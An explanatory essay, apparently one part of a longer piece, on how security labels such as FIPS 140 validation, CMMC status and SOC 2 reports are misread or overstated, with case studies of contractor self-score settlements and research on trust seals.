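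NIST's public record did become more explicit in at least one case. *Certificate #1306*, which NIST issued in June 2010 for Kingston's DataTraveler 4000 drives, has a caveat excluding the software clients that Kingston distributed with them. Because the certificate names the drive itself, a buyer could easily have assumed without the caveat that the laboratory had also tested the login software.

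### The patch problem

Validation applies to one version of a module. Suppose a laboratory tests version 1.0, a researcher finds a serious flaw, and the vendor fixes it in version 1.1. According to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last revised 4 December 2026), version 1.0 keeps its validation and version 1.1 has none, because the programme covers only code that a laboratory has tested. The version with the known flaw can therefore still be called "validated". If an agency installs the fix, the plaintext rule treats its data as unencrypted.

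NIST doesn't want agencies to act on that logic. It strongly recommends patching, and considers it generally best to fix a vulnerability first and revalidate afterwards. But it leaves the decision to each organisation because it has neither the information nor the authority to make it. BSI left users of Check Point's firewall with much the same choice. NIST also asks vendors to get the fixed version tested quickly, and has an expedited process for fixes to publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

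Outside the expedited process, the wait can be long. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, released version 3.5 in April 2025, and that version received its FIPS certificate about 19 months later, in November 2026, as Hurst noted. Because the release added new algorithms, its history doesn't show how long an urgent fix takes, but it does show how far a validated version can trail the current one. The Go library had a similar lag. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026) reported that version 1.0.0 had been under review since December 2025 and that the much later version 1.26.0 had its algorithm certificate.

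Buyers then have to wait for the product's vendor as well. Hurst describes a manufacturer that built OpenSSL into its program, so updating the copy on the customer's computer does not update the one in the program. The customer can only ask the manufacturer for a new build.

Honest vendors have a reason to prefer "compliant". A company that ships security fixes every month can rarely say that its current version is validated, though it can truthfully say that the version descends from a validated one and that it believes nothing important has changed. But "compliant" does not distinguish this company from one that has never sent a module to a laboratory.

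### What changed on 21 September 2026

The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to become historical on 21 September 2026, and *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) repeated that date on the day itself. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* gives both 21 and 22 September. Federal agencies may still buy these modules for existing systems but should no longer put them into new ones. The change does not revoke the certificates or weaken the modules' code, although a historical certificate may not reflect NIST's latest guidance on how to use the module.

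Companies selling replacements described the change more starkly. In *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, written for the cryptography company SafeLogic, Gervis (2025) warned vendors that they could no longer use FIPS 140-2 certificates "to support new acquisitions by federal organizations". That is too strong, because NIST supports purchases for existing systems.

FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, requires validated cryptography, yet it has used "compliant" for modules that a laboratory had not finished testing or NIST had not yet approved. FedRAMP (2026) told providers whose new module was still in the validation queue that they could stay on the historical module or move early to the new one, which it called "the 140-3 compliant version". Either way, they were to record the choice as an open vulnerability. In July, FedRAMP counted 285 modules in review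 and 234 in laboratories, against 614 that had finished. Going by NIST's two lists, the queue was shorter by the end of November.

Vendors could keep using the old label after the change. NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases*, updated a month earlier, allows the phrases and logos for any active or historical validation. Someone reading a brochure cannot tell from the required wording whether the validation is active or historical.

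Some vendors had already blended the terms. WinMagic, which sells encryption software, told customers in *2542 FIPS Compliance* (2025) that its products had long been "FIPS 140-2 compliant" and were now on the Modules In Process list "awaiting full approval", and that its FIPS 140-2 modules were "completely fine and still valid". That last claim was reasonable in April 2025 if those modules had certificates, but a customer who relied on it after September 2026 to choose software for a new federal system would have been wrong. Another supplier, Advantor Systems, told customers plainly in its *PRODUCT UPDATE* that the old validations would become historical and that it was changing its products accordingly.

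New phrases have appeared as well, such as "FIPS 140-3 Tested". Ishikiriyama (2026), in *OpenSC / opensc-pkcs11 is now FIPS 140-3 Tested & Available with wolfCrypt FIPS*, used it to announce a combination of smart-card software with an encryption module from the company wolfSSL. The tests concerned the module's use with that software, but readers could easily think a laboratory had tested the whole combination against the standard. If the module inside has a certificate, NIST's phrase is "FIPS 140-3 Inside", followed by the certificate number.

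A genuine new validation also needs careful reading. Eleven days before the move, Apricorn (2026) announced Level 3 validation under FIPS 140-3 for an encrypted USB drive, the Aegis Secure Key 3.0. In late November, the module for Apricorn's similarly named Aegis Secure Key 3z, 3NX and 3NXC was still on NIST's list of modules at the testing laboratory.

### What NIST can control

NIST has the firmest control over its logos, which it owns as certification marks. To use one, a vendor must complete a form giving an employee's name, the company and the certificate number. By signing NIST's *Guidelines for the use of the FIPS 140-2 logo*, the vendor accepts that NIST may withdraw permission at its discretion and that validation is not an endorsement. The logo must appear with "FIPS 140-2 Validated" or "FIPS 140-2 Inside" and the certificate number, and the same rules apply to FIPS 140-3. If someone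 reports misuse, the programme asks the user to stop and, if the misuse continues, refers the matter to NIST's lawyers.

The certificate number is the most useful part of the claim, because a buyer can check it in a few minutes. The search page shows only active certificates by default, so a buyer who enters a FIPS 140-2 number now should get no result until he selects the historical list. The empty result is a useful warning if he understands what it means.

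Buyers should be more sceptical of the descriptions in NIST's entries, because vendors write them and NIST does not verify them. A buyer who checks an advertisement against the official record may find the same marketing there. Kingston's promise of authentication independent of the PC was one such description. In a later entry, for the Cruzer Enterprise FIPS Edition, SanDisk's description says the drive caters to "the ultra-sensitive security requirements of government agencies and enterprises", which is almost the wording of the reseller's advertisement.

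The list also doesn't show which products contain which modules, so NIST advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter. In it, the vendor should confirm that the product is a validated module or incorporates one, give the certificate number, and state that the module "provides all the cryptographic services in the solution". If the letter doesn't match the public entry, NIST concludes that the vendor is not offering a validated solution.

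The statement about "all the cryptographic services" goes further than either official phrase because it covers the product as well as the module. SanDisk's login program performed cryptographic operations on the PC before it sent the unlocking string, so an honest employee asked to sign that letter would have had to find out what those operations were for. But the letter is self-attestation that nobody checks independently, and it would not catch a product that uses its module for all its cryptography but has a flawed login check.

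Almost none of this applies to the word "compliant." A vendor who writes "FIPS 140-3 compliant" in ordinary type uses neither the logo nor either of the two controlled phrases, so it doesn't have to sign a form or quote a certificate number, and it has no permission that NIST could withdraw. NIST's complaints procedures cover misused logos and faults in validated modules, so they don't cover a "compliant" claim about a product that never had a certificate. A false claim may still break other laws, but NIST expressly allows vendors to use the word, and its definition requires only that they believe the claim is true.

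NIST could close much of this gap by reserving "compliant" for products that contain a validated module and requiring vendors to state the module's certificate number, although vendors with freshly patched modules would then need a different term. Until then, buyers can ask for the certificate number, which a vendor with a validated module should be able to provide.

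## "CMMC ready": readiness and self-scores presented as certification

Unlike a FIPS certificate, which applies to a cryptographic module, a CMMC status applies to a contractor's information systems. Software and consultants' policy templates therefore cannot hold a CMMC status, but sellers still put the CMMC name on them.

The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, set up CMMC because contractors were not meeting their security obligations and were misreporting their compliance, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the scheme's independent assessors. Most of the argument concerns Level 2, for contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts without classifying it. They must meet 110 requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171, covering matters such as logins, audit records, staff training and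 locked doors. Assessors break these requirements down into 320 objectives.

Just over 110 independent assessment organisations (C3PAOs) can assess a contractor and issue a Level 2 certificate. More than 2,000 people hold a different credential, Registered Practitioner, and help contractors prepare. They can truthfully advertise a CMMC credential but cannot certify anyone. Even passing an assessment does not always qualify an organisation for defence contracts. C3PAOs must pass a Level 2 assessment by government assessors, but they cannot use the result for that purpose.

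In 2020, soon after the scheme appeared, Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, warned that some firms were claiming they could issue CMMC certifications. The Department of Defense had not yet approved anyone to do so.

### What a seller can truthfully promise

A contractor that calls itself "CMMC ready" usually means that it expects to pass an assessment, while a software company usually means that its product has features a contractor will need. A contractor that buys such a product can still have much work to do, as The Cyber AB's own experience shows. It had to meet the same 110 requirements. It set up what it called a "compliance-ready" environment on Microsoft's cloud service for government customers and hired an outside provider to run its IT and security. The provider handled some of the 320 objectives and shared responsibility for others, leaving the rest to The Cyber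 AB.

The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC assessors, assessed its own readiness but says its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor". It learned this from a paid mock assessment and from the official assessment by the government's assessors. A small machine shop with a "CMMC ready" software package could misjudge its readiness too.

"CMMC compliant" is a worse description of a product than "CMMC ready". Software can encrypt files and keep logs, but it cannot train staff or close a former employee's account. PreVeil, which sells encrypted e-mail and file storage, described its software more carefully to the Department of Defense, as protecting controlled information for more than 3,000 small and medium contractors. Each contractor still has to assess its own systems or hire someone to do it.

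A consultant who promises to "get you certified" is promising a decision that someone else makes. Under the programme's rules, a consultant who prepared a company may not take part in its certification assessment for three years. The Cyber AB warns that adding software or cloud services without strict control after certification can alter the boundary that the assessors examined, and it would itself have to ask for a reassessment after any significant change to its own network. A certified contractor could therefore put its certificate in question by installing a new product, even one sold as "CMMC compliant".

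The Department's supplier database is not public, so a company that wants to check a supplier's claim has to ask the supplier for its status, its assessment type and the identifier assigned by the database.

### From −203 to 110

Before CMMC, the Department relied on a score that contractors gave themselves, which is still in use. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts points for each of the 110 requirements it has not met. It loses five for a gap that could lead to "significant exploitation of the network" or theft of defence information, three for one with a "specific and confined effect", and one for a gap with a limited or indirect effect. There are 44 five-point requirements, 14 three-point ones and 51 one-point ones, for a total of 313 points, so a company that met none of them would score −203. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because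 a company cannot produce a score without one.

A score of 60 is easy to misread as meeting a little over half the requirements, because there are 110 requirements and the maximum score is 110. A company could get 60 by failing only ten requirements, all of them serious, or by failing 50 minor ones.

The method also deducts three points from a contractor that encrypts its controlled information with a module NIST has not validated, and five from one that does not encrypt it at all, although NIST's programme would treat the data as plaintext in both cases.

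The contractor posts the total to the Department's Supplier Performance Risk System. Nobody has to check it first.

### LOGZONE and MORSECORP

Two companies posted scores near the top of the range and later received scores near the bottom from outsiders.

| | LOGZONE | MORSECORP |
|---|---|---|
| Score the company posted | 110, October 2021 | 104, January 2021 |
| Score from outside | −170, February 2024 | −142, July 2022 |
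| Who gave the outside score | Government assessors | A consultant the company had hired |
| Settlement | $507,144, June 2026 | $4.6 million, March 2025 |
| Admissions | No liability | A list of facts |

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, had two contracts with the US Navy. It had posted a perfect score, according to *Cybersecurity Compliance Remains a False Claims Act Risk*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, but assessors from the Defense Contract Management Agency gave it −170. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*, issued on 18 June 2026, describes the government's allegation that LOGZONE failed to implement certain required controls from May 2021 to March 2025, but does not mention the perfect score.

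A score of −170 means that LOGZONE kept only 33 of the 313 points available, so it can have fully met at most six of the 44 most serious requirements. It had claimed to meet all 44. The posted score had stood for more than two years when the assessors finished, and the dates in the release imply that some controls were still missing a year after that.

LOGZONE settled these allegations without admitting liability, and no court decided whether it had broken the law. The 280-point gap does not prove that anyone lied. A small company may misunderstand a technical requirement or assume that an IT supplier has handled it, though a misunderstanding would have to be very broad to account for a gap that large.

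MORSECORP, a Cambridge, Massachusetts, contractor for the Army and the Air Force, admitted that it had no consolidated written security plans for its systems until January 2021, the month it posted a self-score of 104, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was really −142. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the consultant found it failing 78% of the requirements. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, 11 months later and three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

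According to Byers, Chao and colleagues (2025), the case was the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to correct its score promptly after an outsider gave it a lower one. Defense and Munitions quoted Jack Walbran, a defence contracts lawyer, calling it "almost a roadmap of what not to do". MORSECORP may have posted 104 in good faith, and it did not admit knowing at the time that the score was wrong, but after July 2022 it could no longer claim not to know.

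Because the Justice Department picks cases it can win, these two cases are weak evidence about the typical contractor. Smaller errors seem to be common, though. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, August 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. The Cyber AB offers a plausible reason, which is that the IT staff who do a self-assessment are usually reporting on their own work, and their managers may see every gap as poor performance.

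### How a score becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act, a US law against knowingly submitting false claims for payment to the government, does not mention cybersecurity. It applies to these companies because of their contracts. LOGZONE's contracts included Defense Department clauses that required it to implement the NIST controls and post a score for them. If a contractor sends an invoice under such a contract knowing it has not done the required work, the government can treat the invoice as a false claim. The Justice Department alleged false claims of this kind in both cases. A misleading score is mainly useful as evidence of what the company knew or should have known.

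"Knowing" here includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company that posts 110 without really checking may be liable even if it believed the number. Baker Donelson thinks the Justice Department will treat a gap like LOGZONE's as a knowing misrepresentation. The government must also show that the failure was material, meaning it could have affected the decision to pay. It does not have to show that anyone stole data, and neither release mentions a theft.

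Private citizens, including company insiders, may sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. The MORSECORP case began with such a suit by Kevin Berich, whom Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies as the company's head of security. He received $851,000 from the settlement. Such suits are a serious threat to anyone who posts an invented score, because the people best placed to know it is false can profit from reporting it.

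The threat has limits. Baker Donelson counted nine cybersecurity settlements, worth just over $52 million, in the 2025 financial year, a small number compared with the thousands of companies that handle controlled information. LOGZONE's payment was also modest. Half of it was restitution, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so the penalty for four years of alleged failures was about $250,000.

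The Act also works poorly against sellers of CMMC products. A software company that tells a contractor its program is "CMMC compliant" normally bills the contractor, not the government. Consumer-protection law may apply to the advertisement, but the contractor signed the defence contract and remains answerable for the score. Companies that sell directly to federal agencies are more exposed. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle allegations that it had sold agencies systems with known vulnerabilities.

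### A memo on the word "equivalent"

Contractors that keep defence information with an outside cloud service must ensure that the service meets security requirements "equivalent" to the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. MORSECORP also admitted that it used an e-mail host from January 2018 to September 2022 without ensuring this. Throughout that time, the Department had not explained what a service had to show to count as equivalent. A provider could compare its own controls with FedRAMP's list, decide that they matched, and advertise the result.

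The Department closed that gap in a December 2023 memo. To count as equivalent, a cloud service without a FedRAMP authorisation must meet every control in the Moderate baseline. A FedRAMP-recognised assessor must test the service, and the provider must fix any problems the assessor finds and have the assessor confirm the fixes. The provider must also give the contractor evidence that includes its security plan, the test plan and the assessor's report. The contractor is responsible for checking this evidence.

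NIST defines "FIPS 140-3 compliant" by what the vendor believes, but the Defense Department defined "equivalent" by what an independent assessor has found and the provider can document. A contractor can now ask for specific documents, and a provider that lacks them has no basis for claiming equivalence.

The memo made claims of equivalence more accurate but harder to support and check. Its requirement to fix every finding is stricter than FedRAMP's own rule, which lets authorised services keep a list of known weaknesses and work through it. The Cyber AB complained in August 2026 that the subject was still "fraught with confusion". Contractors have to decide for themselves whether a supplier counts as a cloud service, whether its FedRAMP listing is valid and, if it has none, whether a large body of evidence proves equivalence. Few small firms have anyone qualified to do this. The Cyber AB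 suggested that the Department accept other independent certifications or assess the relevant controls directly. PreVeil, whose own product is a cloud service, also wants the memo changed.

### The suspension of July 2026

The Department was introducing CMMC in phases. In Phase I, contractors assessed themselves and reported a CMMC status. Phase II, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required contractors to hold a C3PAO's certificate to win many contracts that involve controlled information. The Department suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026 in an order signed by its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, told contracting officers in a companion memo to remove requirements for outside assessment from tenders.

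The security requirements did not change. Contractors still have to implement the NIST controls, assess themselves and post accurate scores, and government assessors will still examine some of them. Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?* quotes Duffey as denying that the Department was relaxing its standards: "What we're removing is the bureaucracy of the third-party assessment." The Department still asks for the same strength of security but has given up much of its assurance that contractors provide it.

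Davies argued that the cost was driving small companies out of defence work. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Davies cited Small Business Administration reports as evidence of "prohibitive compliance costs". SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put the estimated cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion. Davies also said there were too few assessors to do all the work by November.

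A month later, in response to the Department's request for comments, the Cyber AB called self-assessment and self-attestation "a failed methodology". It said the Department already had evidence that they do not work, even though contractors can be held liable under the False Claims Act. It saw only two alternatives, government inspectors and accredited private assessors. Inspectors were effective, but the Department could not hire enough of them, which left the private assessors. Since early 2025 about 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates from C3PAOs. About 80% of the C3PAOs were small businesses that had met the same requirements.

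The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in a market for assessments, and parts of its case are weak. Most C3PAOs are already in the security business, so their passing is little evidence of how a family-owned manufacturer would do. The LOGZONE and MORSECORP cases do support its main point, because in each an outsider produced a drastically different score. But government inspectors examined LOGZONE, and MORSECORP's consultant worked privately for the company. Neither case shows how strict a C3PAO will be with a contractor that chose it and pays its fees.

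The burden argument is also incomplete. When the Department asked for the five most prohibitive costs and difficulties, The Cyber AB listed its outside IT provider, Microsoft licences, documentation, the mock assessment and staying compliant afterwards. Only the mock assessment was purely preparation for an outside check, though The Cyber AB also wrote some of the documents just to satisfy assessors. The other expenses come mostly from the NIST requirements, which remain in force. The list has no C3PAO fee because the government assessed The Cyber AB, and a contractor would also have to pay that fee. Even so, a company that spends much less after the suspension may be skipping controls it is still required to have.

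The two sides disagreed less about assessor capacity than it sounded. The Cyber AB counted 1,100 certified assessors and expected to have enough by the end of 2028, when the original plan would have been fully in force. That supports Davies's doubts about November 2026, but it is a better argument for slowing the rollout than for stopping it.

In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the Department, argued against loosening the standard. Many contractors disagreed. By 9 September the Department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request, totalling over 10,000 pages, and more than half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is unsurprising from companies that would have had to pay for the assessments. Davies also wanted the scheme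 to rely less on checks at a single moment. Continuous checking would address a real weakness of certificates, but contractors could also check themselves continuously, with the same conflict of interest as before.

The suspension may have made self-scores riskier for the companies that post them. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* points out that self-assessment is for now the main means of verification, and that this may increase a contractor's exposure under the False Claims Act.

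A task force had 60 days from July to recommend reforms, and Davies promised to publish its report (DefenseScoop, 2026). In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. The Department appears to have made no final decision by early December 2026, and the suspension remains in place.

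For now, tenders may ask only for "Level 1 (Self)" or "Level 2 (Self)". About 2,000 companies hold certificates from a C3PAO, and The Cyber AB wants the Department to guarantee that these will keep their value under any new scheme. Certified companies and companies that assessed themselves can both describe their systems as "CMMC Level 2", so a customer needs to ask whether the status is "(Self)" or "(C3PAO)".

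## Why buyers accept labels as general ratings

Check Point's certification report is public, and anyone can search NIST's list of modules for free. Many buyers still read only the label. They may rely on it because they cannot observe security themselves and the label is the best information they can easily get. Or they may misunderstand what it covers. Others may understand it well enough but need a document that satisfies a purchasing rule or protects them from blame. The remedy depends on the cause, because clearer wording helps buyers who misread a label but not those who only need the document.

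### Hidden quality and costly signals

In a 1970 paper about used cars, the economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the firewalls on the market are secure and worth $10,000 to a customer, and the other half are insecure and worth $4,000. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If a secure firewall costs $8,000 to make, its maker loses money on every sale and leaves the market, so only insecure firewalls remain. Buyers of smart home devices are in a similar position. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* notes that these devices vary considerably in security and that consumers have difficulty telling which are more secure.

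Michael Spence, another economist, worked out in 1973 when a signal can solve the problem. His example was education as a signal to employers, but the condition is general: the signal must cost bad sellers more than good ones. If a label brings in extra income *B*, it separates the two groups when

cost to a secure vendor < B < cost to an insecure vendor

If the label is worth its cost to both kinds of vendor, both will get it and buyers will learn nothing from it.

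A Common Criteria evaluation partly meets this condition. Officials from the American scheme, NIAP, told Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, that nearly all evaluated products had software flaws and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average (*Information Assurance*, 2006). A vendor with a worse product has more to fix, so the certificate should cost it more. But when evaluators found flaws in a feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation and fix only what remained. A vendor could therefore lower the cost by narrowing the scope, without changing the grade on the certificate.

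Vendors could also choose among ten laboratories and negotiate the fee. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) examines how this affects the laboratories. Two of the three researchers had helped break the British card terminals. Vendors prefer laboratories that ask fewer questions and finish sooner. Government bodies review the reports and can withdraw a laboratory's licence, but the researchers knew of no case where this had happened, and laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. If the complaints are accurate, competition makes certification easier to get for the vendors who most need a lenient laboratory.

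### Websites with a TRUSTe seal

Adverse selection in certification occurs when the sellers most eager to get certified are the ones who least deserve it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, measured it for two American seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, also required membership in a local bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

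Edelman assessed how the sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software entered a new e-mail address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared these ratings with which sites held seals in January 2006, across about half a million of the most visited sites.

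| | TRUSTe | BBBOnLine privacy seal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 3 of 287 (1.0%) |
| Untrustworthy sites among those without it | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |
| Share of all untrustworthy sites that had the seal | 0.379% | 0.023% |
| Share of all trustworthy sites that had the seal | 0.169% | 0.055% |

A buyer can use the last two rows to work out how far a seal should change his mind. By Bayes' rule, he multiplies his initial odds that a site is untrustworthy by the ratio of the two shares. For TRUSTe the ratio is 0.379 / 0.169, or about 2.2. If he thinks one unfamiliar site in ten is untrustworthy (odds of 1 to 9), a TRUSTe seal should raise the odds to 2.2 to 9, a probability of about 20%. For BBBOnLine the ratio is about 0.4, so his estimate should fall from 10% to about 4%.

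A label should reassure a buyer only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. If both are equally likely to have it, the buyer should ignore it, and if untrustworthy sellers are more likely to have it, the label should lower the buyer's trust in the seller. How much the buyer's trust should change depends on the ratio of these two likelihoods. The label's fame and the length of its rulebook matter only if they affect that ratio.

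The TRUSTe result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The BBBOnLine result is much less certain. It rests on three untrustworthy sites with the seal, and four more would have made the rate of untrustworthy sites the same with the seal as without it.

SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe did not prohibit, so the comparison is unfair as an audit of TRUSTe's privacy work. A site could send its users hundreds of e-mails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answered this objection by saying that visitors did not know the rules and took a seal as a general sign of good business practice. The comparison is still an appropriate measure of how badly a seal misleads people who read it that way.

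TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings when an early version circulated. It wrote that 12% of applicants on average did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without affecting Edelman's result, because a site can improve its privacy policy and still bundle spyware with its downloads. TRUSTe's record after certification was weaker. Edelman found that it had revoked only two certifications in ten years and had not required a member to change anything in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. TRUSTe's terms also prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications.

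Edelman suggested that visitors might keep trusting a seal, and sites might keep paying for it, even if it was a bad sign, because some visitors learn slowly, judging a seal by the sites that had it in the past, while others never learn. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, which made the seal valuable to the less reputable ones that came later. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, which assumes that good sites stay good. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, endorsed such seals in 1999 and later brought a case against TRUSTe.

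### What shoppers think a label means

Edelman assumed that people misread seals. *Do Consumers Understand the Role of Privacy Seals in E-Commerce?* reports a direct test, a class exercise in which 143 students searched five well-known websites for goods or services, then looked at pictures of seals and marked the ones they recognised. Sixty (42%) recognised TRUSTe, and 41 (29%) recognised BBBOnLine. Twenty-one (15%) recognised "Web Shield", a stars-and-stripes picture from Microsoft's clip art that belonged to no scheme. Only 11 recognised CPA WebTrust, a real seal that required an accountant to inspect the site.

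The students mostly knew that seals are meant to increase trust and that not every applicant gets one. They were unsure whether an outside organisation assessed the site's business practices, which is what separates a seal from the site's own promise. The article concludes that any official-looking graphic has an equal chance of persuading a consumer. That goes too far, since nearly three times as many students recognised the TRUSTe seal as recognised the fake one. The exercise also measured recognition, not purchases. Fewer than a third of the students said they would trust only a site with a seal, so many may have misunderstood seals without relying on them.

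A representative online survey in Germany found a similar mistake about a government label. BSI, which certified Check Point's firewall, also runs a voluntary security label for consumer products. The fixed part of the label records the manufacturer's own assurance that the product meets requirements BSI recognises. Kettner and Lell (2022), in *Consumer Security-Related Knowledge and Behaviour in the Digital Environment*, found that consumers sometimes took this part for a guarantee of security, reading the manufacturer's claim as a finding by BSI, whose name was on the label. The survey did not cover the label's changeable part, so it may overstate how much the whole label would confuse shoppers.

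A security label can influence buyers even when it makes a single, precise claim. In an online shopping experiment by BETA (2025), the Australian government's behavioural economics team, almost 6,000 people chose between smart devices, some with a label and some without. A label stating in plain text the month until which the maker guaranteed security updates made a device 13% more likely to be chosen. Nobody spent real money, so the effect in a shop may be smaller. Still, the experiment gives little support to the fear that precise wording will put customers off.

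### A document for the file

Some buyers would want the certificate even if they fully understood it, because a rule requires it. A US policy of July 2002, for example, required certification for national security systems. According to GAO, NIAP had about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 and 127 by February 2006, with 142 more in evaluation. The scheme was young and would probably have grown anyway, but the rule gave vendors a strong reason to apply.

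The Committee on National Security Systems, which set the rule, required the certificate even though it stated that listing does not by itself mean a product is secure, and shows only that the product met the claims made for it. The committee encouraged agencies to read the Security Target and decide whether it suited them.

GAO found that 15 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products reported benefits. Eleven said the availability of evaluated products helped them make purchasing decisions, nine mentioned thorough and accurate documentation, and one mentioned standardisation. These are mostly benefits to the purchasing process. However, ten agencies had bought evaluated products for systems that the rule did not cover, so they evidently saw some value in evaluation beyond compliance.

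The rule also caused problems. Ten of the 18 agencies complained that the versions on the list were not the latest, and seven complained that the list lacked products they needed. The ten had to choose between the certified version and the latest one, as users of FIPS 140 modules do.

Nobody could tell the agencies how much a certificate should raise their confidence. NIAP had not collected figures on the flaws that evaluators found and vendors fixed, partly because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with the vendors. GAO concluded that the effectiveness of the process had never been measured, and recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures. To apply Edelman's test, a buyer would need both those figures and the number of flaws that turn up in comparable products that were never evaluated.

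A certificate can also protect its owner after something goes wrong. Murdoch and colleagues had dealt with cases in which bank customers disputed transactions. Banks sometimes accused these customers of fraud or of carelessness with their PINs. The banks asked courts and adjudicators to accept the certification of their systems as evidence, but frequently did not disclose the certification reports. Without the report, the customer's expert could not check the limits of what the laboratory had tested.

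Murdoch and colleagues trace this problem to a change in who relies on the results. The banking industry's certification standards descend from the 1970 Ware Report, a study for the US Defense Department. The report assumed that the agency responsible for a computer system would also have it tested, so the agency had every reason to want an honest answer. In card payments, the manufacturer commissions the test, the bank relies on it, and the customer may bear the loss. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that when outsiders have to rely on a certificate, manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory, or the type and level of certification.

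### "SOC 2 certified"

Buyers of business software ask for "SOC 2" more insistently than for any other label. SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a family of reports defined by the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. In a SOC 2 report, a licensed accountant gives an opinion on whether a service company's controls over its customers' data are well designed and working. The report is not a certificate, but the wording "SOC 2 certified" is common. For example, the start-up directory of the Silicon Valley investor Y Combinator (2026) describes the fraud-detection company Inscribe as "SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certified". "Certified" is accurate only for ISO 27001, a standard for which certification bodies issue certificates.

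In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explained how a SOC 2 examination differs from a certification. The word "certified" exaggerates how uniform the results are, but not how thorough a proper examination is, since the accountant's work gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. An examination can cover any combination of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Two companies with the same badge may therefore have had quite different things examined. The badge also leaves out the accountant's opinion, which is the point of the report and may be unfavourable. "SOC 2 compliant" is no better, since the same journal's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the term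 "compliance".

The compliance company Scytale has marketed SOC 2 to start-ups as a way to avoid losing sales. During New York's Tech Week in June 2026, it hired billboards and an LED truck to tell them that a prospect had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI*). Clarence Chio, chief executive of the software company Coverbase, says that procurement teams demand the report, and once a supplier hands it over, everyone "breathes a little easier and moves on".

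A market like that rewards the cheapest acceptable document. Dozens of software vendors now help companies collect evidence for the accountant, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien, a director at the auditing firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from such a source can be identical apart from the client's logo. Accountants have a financial interest in criticizing these vendors, because only accountants may sign SOC 2 reports and the vendors are driving down their fees. But the journal also acknowledged that a cheap report may fulfil a contract despite obvious deficiencies, as one would expect if many customers need the document more than the information in it.

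In March 2026 an anonymous author, deepdelver, made a much more serious accusation in *Delve* against the vendor of that name, a start-up backed by Y Combinator and valued at $300 million. Deepdelver alleged that the company hosted "trust pages" listing security measures that nobody had implemented. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* summarises the other allegations, which include identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of controls, and certification by unaccredited overseas firms. Delve disputed the claims and attributed the reports' similarity to standard industry templates. Several customers announced that they were moving to rivals, and The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator had quietly dropped the company.

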